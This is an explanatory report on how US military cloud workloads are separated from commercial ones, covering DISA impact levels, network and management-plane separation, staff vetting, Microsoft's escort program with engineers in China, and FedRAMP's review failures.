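- Staff must manage the cloud from a protected part of the network set aside for that work. They can do this remotely through dedicated virtual desktops.
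- The equipment must stand in a separate room, a cage or, at the least, locked cabinets.
- An automated system using tokens, biometrics or both must control entry, record who comes and goes, and raise an alert after failed attempts. Either the department or the building's owner may run it.
- The building's owner must watch access to the space with cameras and an intrusion alarm. DISA strongly recommends that the department also install its own cameras and motion alarms inside.

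Commercial data centre space that the department leases and directly controls counts as fully on-premises, even if it isn't on a base. In the virtual version, a civilian company still runs the building under its own security policies, and the military boundary is the walls of the cage.

DISA does not automatically extend a commercial service's authorization to the cage, because the cage holds a new copy of the service that has to be assessed. Some of the earlier findings may carry over if DISA has already reviewed the data centre that houses the cage. This makes a commercial building that DISA has reviewed more attractive than a new site, which probably helps to keep military and civilian computing in the same buildings.

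A technician working for another customer might notice the cage, its cameras and its card reader, but nothing would be visible from the street. The most useful evidence is probably the entry log, which would show how often people visited and perhaps when they brought in new equipment. The building's owner may well hold that log, but it would not show what the servers were doing.

### From 100 military servers to 300

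Suppose a provider has 1,000 identical servers, of which 100 do defence work. Each server draws one kilowatt and each rack holds 20 servers, so the military share is five racks and 100 kilowatts. The defence customer now wants 300 servers, and the provider takes the extra 200 from its civilian stock.

On a separate site, the provider has to bring in ten more racks, which triples the site's electricity use to 300 kilowatts. If the power connection and cooling were sized for five racks, builders will have to enlarge them, and satellite images might show the new cooling units. Anyone watching the gate would also see the delivery lorries.

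If the military has **a separate building on a shared campus**, the ten racks may only need to be moved across a car park. A meter on the military building would show the same tripling. But the campus would draw 1,000 kilowatts both before and after the move, so an observer who could measure only the main power line would not detect it.

If the military servers are in a cage, workers can add ten more racks by extending the fence around them or wheeling them inside. They also have to change the network cables and perhaps add locks and cameras. The job might take a few weeks. People in the hall would see a cage three times as large, but the building's outline and electricity use would stay the same.

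For **reserved servers**, the customer orders 200 more and the provider's software assigns them, so nobody has to enter the hall. This could take only minutes if the servers are free. If they are busy, the provider first has to find other machines for the civilian work.

With **virtual machines on shared servers**, there may be no dedicated military servers to count. Military work equal to 100 full servers could be spread across all 1,000, using a tenth of each, and the increase would raise that to three tenths. In both cases, all 1,000 servers would do some military work and none would do only military work. On the stricter reading of DISA's guide, a level 5 system could not share servers this way with state or private customers.

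Reserved servers are the hardest case for an outside observer because the provider has separated the machines, but the separation is almost invisible. The reserved servers are the same models in the same racks as the others. Their electricity use depends on their workload, not on who rents them. A change from light office work to heavy simulation might raise the hall's consumption, but so might a busy week for a bank that rents servers there.

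The reserved servers may not be in one hall. If the provider assigns them as Azure does, the extra 200 could come from anywhere in the region or zone. A list of 300 serial numbers given to an inspector on Monday might be slightly wrong by Friday, because some servers had failed and the software had moved their work to others.

The increase would still appear in the provider's records. Azure normally limits a customer to 3,000 virtual processors on dedicated hosts in each region. Adding 200 hosts with 64 virtual processors each would require 12,800, so the customer would have to ask Microsoft for a higher limit. Each host would also appear on the monthly bill, with its virtual machines listed at a price of zero.

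## Separating networks and administration

A defence customer can have its own servers, or even its own building, and still share a network and administrative tools with the provider's other customers. The network is easier to separate than administration because the military controls one end of the network, while the provider has to be able to reach its own machines wherever they are.

### Following a request at level 5

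In the earlier example, an Army command ran an unclassified system for movement orders at level 5. When an officer on a base opens it to see when a convoy leaves, the request takes roughly this route under the January 2025 edition of DISA's guide:

1. The officer's computer sends the request over NIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for unclassified work.
2. NIPRNet carries it to a boundary cloud access point, which is a set of firewalls and monitoring devices between the military network and commercial clouds.
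3. At a "meet-me point", in a commercial building where many companies connect their networks, a short fibre-optic cable joins the military's router to the provider's.
4. The provider's private network takes the request to the cloud region without using the internet.
5. Inside the region, the request meets the customer's own defences. In a level 5 design that Oracle published, traffic first enters a small network of firewalls, intrusion detection and load balancers. A second one holds the tools for logins and software patches, and the application runs behind them.
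6. The application checks who the officer is and sends the answer back the same way.

An officer normally proves their identity with a digital certificate on a military smart card. The administrators who order servers for the officer's command also use the cloud provider's own account system. GovCloud logins are separate from those for the rest of AWS, so someone who stole a bank's AWS password couldn't use it to get into the Army's account.

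The access point mainly protects the military network from the cloud. It lets replies through, but it blocks traffic that starts in the cloud or in the provider's management plane unless the department has approved it. It doesn't protect the movement-order system itself, so the command needs firewalls inside the region. A commercial cloud with a level 5 authorization normally also has an internet connection for its other customers. The provider must show that nobody could use its network as a back door from the internet into NIPRNet.

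Traffic to a public website at level 2 does not pass through the access point. The site's internet address belongs to the provider, so an outsider can probably work out which company hosts it. A level 5 system has a military address, and members of the public who use the system normally reach it through the military's internet gateways. An outsider tracing the route probably could not follow it past those gateways.

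Backups of level 5 data usually travel between the provider's sites over its private network, without passing through the access point. DISA requires the same separation at both sites but generally not on the network between them, provided the data is protected in transit. The Army's backups may therefore travel over the same long-distance cables as a bank's.

DISA also requires level 5 systems to keep working for NIPRNet users if the department cuts that network off from the internet. This is a useful test of independence, but only on the military's side, because the provider's management systems could still be using the internet during the cutoff.

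### Following a request at level 6

Secret data travels over SIPRNet, the Secret counterpart to NIPRNet. To open the command's targeting system, the officer needs a computer on that network and a different login token.

SIPRNet extends into the provider's building through a router and an optical switch. Between the base and the building, the traffic may run over a commercial carrier's lines, encrypted with algorithms that the NSA has approved for national security systems. It then passes through an access point into the region's closed environment. Some senior officials can reach Secret systems over the internet while travelling, using special equipment, the same grade of encryption and approved gateways.

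A Secret region that its provider calls air-gapped may still have cables leading out of the building. Encryption and gateways, rather than a physical gap, separate its traffic from other traffic on those cables. An inspector who found a commercial fibre line there couldn't conclude that the region wasn't isolated.

The line also would not show how much computing happens behind it, since a simulation can occupy thousands of chips for a week and then send back a few pages of results.

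### Why the management plane is the hardest part to separate

Users need access only to their own applications, but the management plane needs access to every machine and more power over it than any user has. Providers also save a lot of money by running many regions with one set of tools, and engineers who find a dangerous flaw want to fix it everywhere at once. A fully separate management plane needs its own copy of every tool and its own staff on call at night, even if the region is small.

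Most of its functions have some link to the commercial business:

| Function | Link at level 5 | Link at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates: installing new software and fixes | Much the same code as the commercial cloud, perhaps through shared tools | Much the same code, but cleared staff install it |
| Monitoring: watching for faults and attacks | May run from systems that also watch other regions | Stays inside the Secret environment |
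| Billing: counting usage and charging for it | In GovCloud, goes through a commercial account | Some total presumably has to reach the company's accounts |
| Capacity planning: deciding how many servers to buy | The provider owns the usage data and can plan for all its regions together | Someone presumably has to tell the company's buyers how many servers to order |

Billing is the best-documented link. AWS ties each GovCloud account to a commercial account, which handles payments and usage reports. According to AWS's public sector blog, customers can also use the commercial account to recover access to the GovCloud account. Someone who took over the commercial account might therefore be able to get into the government account, depending on what checks AWS makes during a recovery.

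AWS recommends using the commercial account only for billing, recovery and a few actions that need the highest privileges. A customer who also uses AWS's tool for managing groups of accounts has to keep separate groups for commercial and government accounts.

Under DISA's rules, the provider normally owns the logs it creates about a military customer's use of the service, including data for billing, capacity planning and monitoring the health of the machines. The customer owns its data, and the provider may not search it for purposes outside the contract. A company could therefore know quite precisely how much computing the Army uses without being allowed to look at the Army's data, such as movement orders.

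### What the American rules require of it

DISA's separation rule covers the provider's management systems, so on the stricter reading, level 5 might require separate management machines too. But DISA's description of a typical commercial cloud at levels 4 and 5 accepts that the management plane may connect to the provider's corporate network, that either may connect to the internet, and that both may extend worldwide and connect to other cloud services.

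DISA tells its assessors to consider how far a service's management plane is integrated with the provider's corporate network or general commercial management plane, but adds, "No specifics are provided regarding this consideration currently." Assessors therefore have no standard for judging the degree of integration, and two providers with very different arrangements could both pass.

The department also admits that it can't dictate how a company designs commercial services that aren't dedicated to the department. It recommends that providers keep their management systems apart from the machines that run customers' work. This is sensible, but a provider could do it and still use the same systems to manage the Army's servers and a bank's.

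The June 2026 edition may have changed some of this. In commentary on it, InfusionPoints advises providers to trace who can reach a military system through shared tools, support queues, automation and emergency procedures. This advice suggests that such links are still common.

The rule for level 6 is much firmer. The management plane must sit inside the closed Secret environment, or in another one on SIPRNet. Provider staff may work from a different site, but they must use an approved, encrypted connection and dedicated Secret management systems, not the console they use for the commercial cloud.

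The physical location of servers is a poor guide to whether their networks and administration are separate. A commercial provider may install an unclassified cloud on a military base and manage it through an encrypted tunnel from its own offices elsewhere, as long as an internal access point protects the military network. A locked cage in a commercial data centre can be more independent, because it loses its "virtually on-premises" status if the provider connects it to a shared management plane.

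An inspector checking whether two regions are separate would probably learn more from a list of the management plane's connections than from a tour of the buildings.

### How new software crosses an air gap

An isolated region needs new software as often as any other, but it can't download it. Providers differ in the details, and the usual sequence is something like this:

1. Engineers in the commercial business write the code and test it, often by running it in ordinary regions first.
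2. An automated system packages the code and adds a digital signature, which lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the package since.
3. Staff or automated tools scan the package for malicious code.
4. The package crosses to the isolated side. Someone may carry it in on a disk, or it may go through a data diode, a device with a light source on the outside and a light sensor on the inside. There is no light source on the inside, so nothing can travel back.
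5. Cleared staff check the signature, try the package on a few machines and then install it across the region.

Oracle runs its classified regions from secure operations centres. It requires everyone who handles updates or security patches in those regions to have the necessary citizenship and clearance, but the engineers who wrote the code may have neither.

Because of the one-way crossing, fixes tend to reach an isolated region later than a commercial one. A data diode can't return a message to confirm that a file arrived intact, so the sender typically adds extra copies or error-correcting data. If the software fails, its developers can't inspect the machine. Someone inside has to describe the fault, have the description reviewed for classified information and send it out by another route.

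The air gap removes the network connection between the regions, but the software on both sides is still largely the same. Oracle's policy is to offer the services in its commercial regions in government and classified regions too, after accreditation. Customers get new features, and Oracle doesn't have to maintain a second product. However, a flaw in the commercial version is probably also present in the Secret one, and an attacker can look for such flaws by renting the commercial service for a few dollars and studying it at leisure.

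Malicious code is a worse problem if someone inserts it before step 2, because the package would then carry a valid signature and cross the gap with everything else. The scan might catch it, but an intelligence service would presumably test its code against such scans. The air gap would still help a great deal, because the code couldn't easily receive commands or send stolen data back. But it could delete files or shut machines down on a preset date.

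If the commercial business stopped sending updates because of a bankruptcy or a dispute, an air-gapped region could probably run for months on the software it had. After that, unfixed flaws would accumulate, and new server models might not work with the old code. The region can operate without the commercial cloud but depends on it for development. A government that wanted more independence would need the source code and engineers who could maintain it, which would cost far more than a second building.

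### Encryption with keys the customer holds

Even with good network separation, the provider's own administrators might read the customer's data. DISA therefore requires that military customers be able to encrypt stored data with keys that they alone control. They can do this in three ways:

- They can run their own key servers on the military network.
- They can rent a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, and manage it themselves.
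- They can use the provider's key management service if the NSA has evaluated and approved it. An evaluation takes at least three months.

The Army's system encrypts a movement order before saving it to disk. A technician who removes the disk, or a hacker who copies it, cannot read the order without the key.

The customer can also destroy data by destroying its encryption key. If the command moves to another provider, it can make everything it leaves behind unreadable, including backups, without the old provider's help. To erase one project without losing the others, the command must use a separate key for each project.

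Encryption of stored data has limits. A program usually has to decrypt data in memory before working on it. This also briefly exposes the key, and DISA requires providers to keep that exposure as short as possible. Whether the provider's staff could read a running machine's memory depends on the hypervisor. AWS's Nitro design makes such access much harder because it has no command line for anyone to log in to. Some applications can't use customer-held keys at all, in which case the authorizing official has to accept the risk. Encryption also can't stop a provider from switching the servers off.

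If the keys and the hypervisor work as intended, the provider can see little of what the customer is running. It can still see how many servers the customer has, which chips they contain, when they are busy and how much data goes in and out. It can't readily tell whether a busy group of servers is forecasting the weather for a fleet or choosing targets, so it may not know the answer when asked about a military customer's conduct.

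With the provider's cooperation, a treaty inspector could count servers and hours, but would need the customer's cooperation to learn what they were used for. The customer could destroy its encryption keys before the inspector arrived. The usage logs would survive, because the provider normally owns them and has to keep audit records for a set period. An agreement limiting the amount of military computing would therefore be easier to check than one limiting what the military computes, provided someone had already established which accounts were military.

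### The breach of Cloud One

The US Air Force's Cloud One shows how administration can join systems that run on different companies' machines. The Air Force started it in 2017 as a single platform for its applications, and it combines the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. SAIC ran the platform for the Air Force as prime contractor until 2025, when Leidos took over.

On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's flagship computing platform. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) cited three people familiar with the matter. Two of them said the breach was discovered within the previous month or so, during work to upgrade the system, and that the discovery had disrupted the platform. Reuters couldn't establish who the hackers were, how far the intrusion extended or whether they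 stole any data. The Air Force declined to discuss the breach.

One source told Reuters that the attackers used a still-unidentified software flaw, according to ThreatRoundup's *Air Force's Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026). The breach also delayed software updates and the transfer of applications to the platform.

A day later the Associated Press published a calmer account, which ABC News ran as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts* (2026). One anonymous person said the hackers got in early in 2026 and called the breach a "minor nuisance" that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. The person also said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. Two White House councils were still investigating.

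The dates in the two accounts are compatible if the hackers were inside for months before anyone noticed. The reassurance about critical systems is harder to judge, because it comes from one unnamed person and the investigation hadn't finished. Cloud One hosts scores of applications, including one that combines air defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. Stone and Satter say the platform also handles pay and personnel records. It isn't publicly known whether the hackers reached any of these.

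It is also not publicly known whether the intruders entered one provider's cloud or the layer that joins all four. If they entered one provider's cloud, the separation between the companies may have contained the damage. But a common platform usually needs a central way to manage accounts and deploy software, and an intruder who controlled that might reach applications on all four clouds without breaking any company's hypervisor or crossing between their buildings.

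## Separating staff and checking the provider's claims

The provider's own administrators can log in to a management plane that hackers would have to break into, so the Defense Department restricts who these administrators may be. The written restrictions are fairly strict, but for nearly a decade engineers in China helped maintain defence systems on Microsoft's cloud, and senior Pentagon officials said they hadn't known.

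### Who may touch the systems

DISA sets a nationality rule and a minimum background investigation for each impact level. The investigations run from Tier 1, the lightest, to Tier 5. The table gives the rules as of January 2025. DISA changed the rules on foreign staff in September 2025 and the vetting rules in June 2026.

| Impact level | Nationality of the provider's staff | Minimum investigation | Cleaners and repair staff |
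|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any | Tier 1 | No separate rule |
| 4 | US citizens, US nationals and "US persons", chiefly permanent residents | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or an escort |
| 5 | Same as level 4 | Tier 2 without access to customer data, Tier 4 with it | Tier 2, or an escort |
| 6 | US citizens only | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance; Tier 5 for posts with government-wide or worldwide impact | Tier 3, or an escort |

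DISA's own summary table also lists Tier 3 for some level 5 posts, which doesn't match its text.

Not every administrator needs the most thorough check. If staff at level 5 get only temporary or narrowly limited access, a supervisor with a Tier 4 investigation can oversee colleagues with Tier 2. At level 6, anyone who enters a shared room alone must meet that room's entry requirement, even if their job requires less. The provider also needs at least five people with Tier 5 investigations for higher-level meetings with the government.

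DISA doesn't enforce all of the rules. Defence policy requires administrators of defence systems to log in with a token from a federal agency or a specially approved issuer, but the department doesn't yet enforce this for cloud providers' staff. It also exempts commercial providers below level 6 from the military's training standards, because it would be hard to change how a company with many other customers hires and trains people.

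Escorting works well for a plumber, because an escort who knows nothing about plumbing can still see whether the plumber opens a server cabinet. Supervising someone who repairs the server is harder. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal technical standards, had recommended escorts for such work who are both cleared and "technically qualified".

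### Why a global company finds the rules expensive

Microsoft has large operations in India, China and the European Union. A cloud consists of many separate services, and often only the engineers who work on a service know how to fix it.

Suppose eight engineers in three countries understand one storage service. To keep foreigners away from the government's copy, Microsoft would need a second group in the United States. Its members would have to know the service equally well, pass the background investigations and answer calls at night, although the government regions might need them only a few times a month. Microsoft would have to do the same for every other service.

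Defense Department officials suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who handled the talks, told ProPublica that the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government. He also argued that the government already used software without knowing the nationality of the people who wrote it. He had once asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in an IBM product, and the official couldn't say.

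Crowley had a point, since even air-gapped regions run code written by engineers who may have neither citizenship nor clearance. But a finished product normally goes through testing before installation, whereas an engineer repairing a fault sends commands to a running system, often with little time for review.

Microsoft settled on escorts, who cost much less than a second set of engineers. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied them, advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour. It had about 50 escorts, so if they all worked full time, their wages would have totaled roughly $2 million to $3 million a year. With escorts, Microsoft's engineers abroad could keep supporting both government and commercial customers.

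### How a command got from China to the Pentagon's cloud

A digital escort is a cleared US worker who enters commands into a government system on behalf of an engineer without clearance. ProPublica described the procedure as follows:

1. A Microsoft cloud product used by the Defense Department needs a repair or an update.
2. An engineer in China files an online ticket to take on the work.
3. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket.
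4. The two meet on Teams, Microsoft's video and chat service, where the engineer briefly explains the job. It might be a change to a firewall, a bug fix or a search through logs.
5. The engineer sends the commands, and the escort copies and pastes them into the federal cloud.

Microsoft used escorts for systems at levels 4 and 5. DISA barred foreign persons from "access" to such systems. Microsoft said its global engineers had no direct access because an American entered every command. That may be right on a narrow reading of the rule, but those engineers decided what the system would do, and the escort often couldn't tell whether the commands were safe.

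Insight Global's advertisement required a Secret clearance but listed particular technical skills as only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Many escorts were former military personnel who already had a clearance. One of them told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a file called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful, the escort who ran it would have no idea.

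As further safeguards, Microsoft logged what happened in each session, reviewed code automatically and had a US employee check requests through a process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said these controls made the remaining risk minimal. Insight Global said it evaluated escorts' technical skills and trained them.

The logs would probably help investigators after an attack, but they might not stop one. The escort who spoke to ProPublica was sure that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but not that they would catch it before it caused damage. Engineers also keep what they learn during an escorted session. According to people involved in the work, the foreign engineers learned details of how the federal cloud was built that hackers could exploit.

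Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer misused the arrangement. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, speculated that it might explain some past attacks. But the arrangement would give a spy an obvious opportunity, and experts on Chinese law say an engineer in China could hardly refuse a request from the security services.

### What Microsoft told the government

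Microsoft began using escorts around 2016, and the practice continued under four presidential administrations. A former employee in cybersecurity strategy said that before the practice began, they had opposed it as too risky. A project manager who helped hire the first escorts through Lockheed Martin doubted that the low pay would attract people with the "right eyes" for the work.

At least one warning reached the Defense Department. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, contacted a department hotline and several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath and spoke to three other people. That August the office closed the case, saying it was a matter for DISA's management, and gave them the information. Yet when ProPublica asked about escorts the following year, DISA's spokesman at first couldn't find anyone who had heard of them.

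Microsoft said in its defence that it had disclosed the arrangement and the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan, dated 28 February 2025, that Microsoft submitted to DISA. Microsoft discussed escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, in a few paragraphs headed "Escorted Access". It wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who requested access.

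The plan did not mention China or foreign engineers, and Microsoft did not explain that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. A DISA reviewer who knew the nationality rule could easily have assumed that "non-screened" meant Americans who hadn't yet had background checks.

So Microsoft had disclosed that it used escorts, but not the most important fact. DISA still reviewed and accepted the 2025 plan. Microsoft told ProPublica that its plans had contained similar wording for years. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, partly blamed the questions officials asked, describing the situation as a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

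### What changed after July 2025

ProPublica published its investigation on Tuesday, 15 July 2025. By Friday, Microsoft had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Pentagon's cloud deals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft no longer using Chinese engineers to maintain Pentagon computer systems*. Senator Jeanne Shaheen wrote to him asking for the review's scope and results.

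Hegseth announced further steps in a video on 27 August, according to MeriTalk. The department sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and required an outside audit of the escort program. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*, the audit was to cover the code and other submissions from Chinese nationals. A separate inquiry would examine whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. ProPublica reported that the department didn't publish the letter, which was milder than the formal notice that can lead to a contract's termination.

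Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access defence systems. The rules DISA issued in September were looser. They limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to. Providers must also log the identities of the escort and the person escorted, the escorted person's country of origin, and the commands run and settings changed, according to ProPublica.

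These rules directly address the weakest points of the old system. But they also seem to allow in writing what the January guide appeared to forbid, since an engineer in India or Germany can now work on a level 5 system under escort. Finding enough qualified escorts will probably be difficult, because people who can judge an engineer's code can often write it themselves and don't usually work for $18 an hour.

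Congress put the ban into the defense policy law for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The law requires the defense secretary to deny individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea any direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. Indirect access includes an engineer dictating commands for someone else to enter. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* adds that the ban applies even when a US citizen supervises the work, and that the department must check its existing cloud contracts for violations.

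Summaries of the law disagree about whom it covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of those countries. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* also refers to individuals "in" them. Only the first description would cover a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Seattle, and only the second would cover an American working in Shanghai. A provider would need to check the statute before assigning either of them.

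The law also required a briefing to the congressional defence committees by 1 June 2026 and further briefings in each of the next three years. The briefings must cover security incidents and how well the controls work, ProPublica reported. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published the results of its audit or its inquiry. By mid-July 2026, it had told ProPublica that it couldn't comment on whether the inquiry had found anything.

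### Escorts in the civilian cloud

Microsoft also used escorts in its Government Community Cloud, a service for sensitive but unclassified civilian work. Engineers in China worked through them to help maintain the cloud for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Justice Department's antitrust division had used this cloud for criminal and civil investigations. After ProPublica asked about the arrangement, Microsoft said it was taking steps similar to those for its defence customers.

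The other three big providers denied using Chinese support, but in different terms. AWS said it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts", and Oracle made a similar statement about federal customers. Neither statement rules out engineers in other countries. Google said that its public-sector business had no digital escort program and that its staff for sensitive systems met the government's rules on location, citizenship and clearance.

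### How a service gets its approval

Microsoft's plan was one document in a longer procedure. For a new service at level 4 or 5, the steps are usually these:

1. A defence organisation agrees to sponsor the service.
2. The provider writes a system security plan, which explains how it meets each requirement.
3. An accredited assessment company, which the provider hires and pays, tests the controls and writes a report. The same company normally checks the FedRAMP and defence requirements together.
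4. DISA's assessment team reviews the report, any earlier FedRAMP files and documents from the provider. It also considers matters outside the standard list of controls, such as the sites where the service runs and the nationality of the people who manage it.
5. The team summarises the remaining risk, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant the provisional authorization.

The review can be shorter if another agency has already approved the service. DISA warns its assessors to read such approvals carefully, because a civilian agency may have accepted risks that the military shouldn't. Still, for level 4 it recognises a FedRAMP High authorization after a few more checks, including one on the provider's clearance policy. A company that runs its software on someone else's cloud inherits that cloud's results, good or bad.

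After approval, the provider submits vulnerability scans every month and undergoes a new outside assessment every year. It must give 30 days' notice of a significant change and six months' notice of a possible change of ownership. It isn't clear that moving a support team from one country to another would count as a significant change, because FedRAMP defines the term by the scope and boundary of the approved service.

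When DISA tightens its rules, an already authorized provider has until its next annual assessment to comply, so an approved service may still be following the previous rules. DISA can revoke an authorization, but it calls this "an extreme measure" and would first work with the provider to fix the problem.

### Why level 6 starts with a contract

A provider needs a federal contract for classified work before its site can get the clearance that level 6 requires. The contract comes with a form, the DD-254, that sets out the security requirements. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can then clear the facility. The provider also needs cleared staff, including some of its top managers, to manage the service. Finally, an assessor tests the service, and DCSA and DISA jointly review the report.

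This creates a circular problem, since the department normally requires an authorization before it awards a cloud contract. DISA acknowledges that a newcomer can't get a level 6 authorization in advance. A company whose service already runs in a cleared facility under another contract doesn't have this problem. The rule makes sense because the government has little reason to clear buildings it may never use. But it favours companies that already do classified work, which probably helps keep the number of level 6 providers small.

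### What assessors see and what they take on trust

| Question | What assessors or officials can check directly | What they take from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Is the building secure? | Locks, entry controls and other physical protections | The list of sites |
| Does the software have known flaws? | The controls tested in the yearly assessment | Monthly scan reports |
| Could the provider read the customer's encryption keys? | The NSA tests the key service where it can | Written assurances where testing isn't feasible |
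| Who runs the systems? | The screening process, and demonstrations of how staff work | Who does the work each day, and from which country |
| Where is data encrypted as it moves between servers? | Very little without the provider's help | Diagrams and explanations |

Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the company it paid to assess its services, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos didn't answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the people under escort could be foreign. Kratos described its task as determining whether "security controls are documented accurately". An assessor could watch an escort at work and confirm that the process matched the plan without asking where the engineer was located.

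Even a demonstration can be misleading. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company, over a cloud platform the company sold to the government. Prosecutors allege that she hid the platform's deficiencies from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which said it had brought the matter to the government's attention itself.

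### Five years of questions about GCC High

A review can fail even when officials ask the right question. ProPublica reported in March 2026 on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft package of email and office software for highly sensitive unclassified data. The package went to FedRAMP after the Justice Department approved it for its own use in early 2020.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams that showed how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said it was too difficult to make these for every service, so they agreed to begin with email. Over three years, the reviewers spent 480 hours on the package and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but never got the detail they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

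A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. That team finished reviewing only two of the many services, found problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed flaws, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, mainly because several agencies already depended on it, but warned of unknown risks in a cover report. FedRAMP's rules had allowed those agencies to adopt the product during the review, and each new user made it harder to refuse authorization.

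Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". He may be partly right, but the reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

The assessors' role is more worrying. A former FedRAMP reviewer says that Kratos and another firm, Coalfire, privately admitted that they struggled to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence, knowing that they might not want to put them in a report on a paying client. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. If the reviewer is right, the official reports were more favourable than the assessors' real opinions.

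Around 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already found that agencies' own cloud reviews were sometimes poor. FedRAMP had authorized many of these services even though details were missing. FedRAMP has since lost much of its staff and now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million.

The agency that houses FedRAMP says its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give other agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Those agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so they rely on the assessors, who depend on what the provider shows them. The Justice Department allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver, but it learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had been servicing Microsoft's GCC High. Microsoft says it had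 told Justice officials about foreign engineers before 2020, but it acknowledges that its written plan didn't mention them.

### What an approval proves

DISA defines a provisional authorization as an "acknowledgement of risk". When the Army command from the earlier example chooses an approved level 5 service, it knows that an accredited company tested the service's controls and that DISA accepted the remaining risk, and it can read the file. The approval doesn't prove that the file is complete or that the provider's staff follow the plan every day. DISA doesn't even treat the approval as proof that the service meets all the policies for connecting to NIPRNet.

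The command can reduce some of this uncertainty through its contract. DISA lets customers require stricter background investigations than the minimum, though they may have to pay for them. The command could also ask the provider which countries people work in if they can cause instructions to run on its system, even when someone else types them. The September 2025 logs should contain this information for escorted sessions, so the command could check the provider's answer against them.

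The public can see that a service has an authorization but almost none of the evidence behind it. DISA said Microsoft's escort documents were "not releasable to the public", and the Pentagon treats security plans as proprietary. They have decent reasons, since a detailed plan would also help an attacker. But a foreign inspector or journalist can learn from an American approval only that DISA accepted a claim about separation, and can't use it to check the claim.

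ProPublica uncovered the escorts mostly by other means. After a tip from a Microsoft source, its reporters found a comment by Schiller on LinkedIn, the job advertisement and more than 100 people with links to the work. They also found several Microsoft patents that named the escort system's inventors. DISA's spokesman had by then asked more than three dozen colleagues about escorts without success. After Microsoft pointed the reporters to its security plan, they told DISA to search it for the word "escort". A few days later, the agency confirmed that the program existed.

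## Finding military work outside the dedicated regions

DISA assesses a cloud service only after someone has proposed it for military use. Some military work runs in buildings and regions whose names don't indicate it. The US Army, for example, is leasing parts of its bases to companies that plan to run mostly commercial data centres there. An Israeli intelligence unit kept recordings of phone calls in an ordinary Microsoft region in the Netherlands.

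### Private data centres on Army land

US law lets the armed services lease out land that they don't fully use but want to keep. The company that takes the lease must pay at least its fair market value, in cash or in kind. In January 2026, the Army offered land on these terms at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the leases work like this:

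1. The Army appraises the lease, which sets the minimum rent.
2. A company takes the land for 50 years. It designs, finances, builds and owns the data centre, and the project must be viable without any money or commitment from the Army.
3. The company runs the data centre as a commercial business.
4. Before the lease expires, the company restores the land to its earlier condition.

The Army said it aimed to maximize its financial return, so someone who read only this notice would have had little reason to expect military computing in the buildings. But CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports that the Army prefers payment in kind, which could mean electricity, new infrastructure on the base or computing power. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would get a dedicated portion of each site's computing for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. The developers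 may sell the rest.

In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations, as it announced in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026).

| | Fort Bliss | Dugway Proving Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Carlyle, an investment firm | CyrusOne, a data centre operator that funds managed by KKR and BlackRock own |
| Land | 1,384 acres | 1,201 acres |
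| Planned size | 2.5 to 3 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Reported cost | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Planned opening | Fiscal year 2027 | Fiscal year 2029 |

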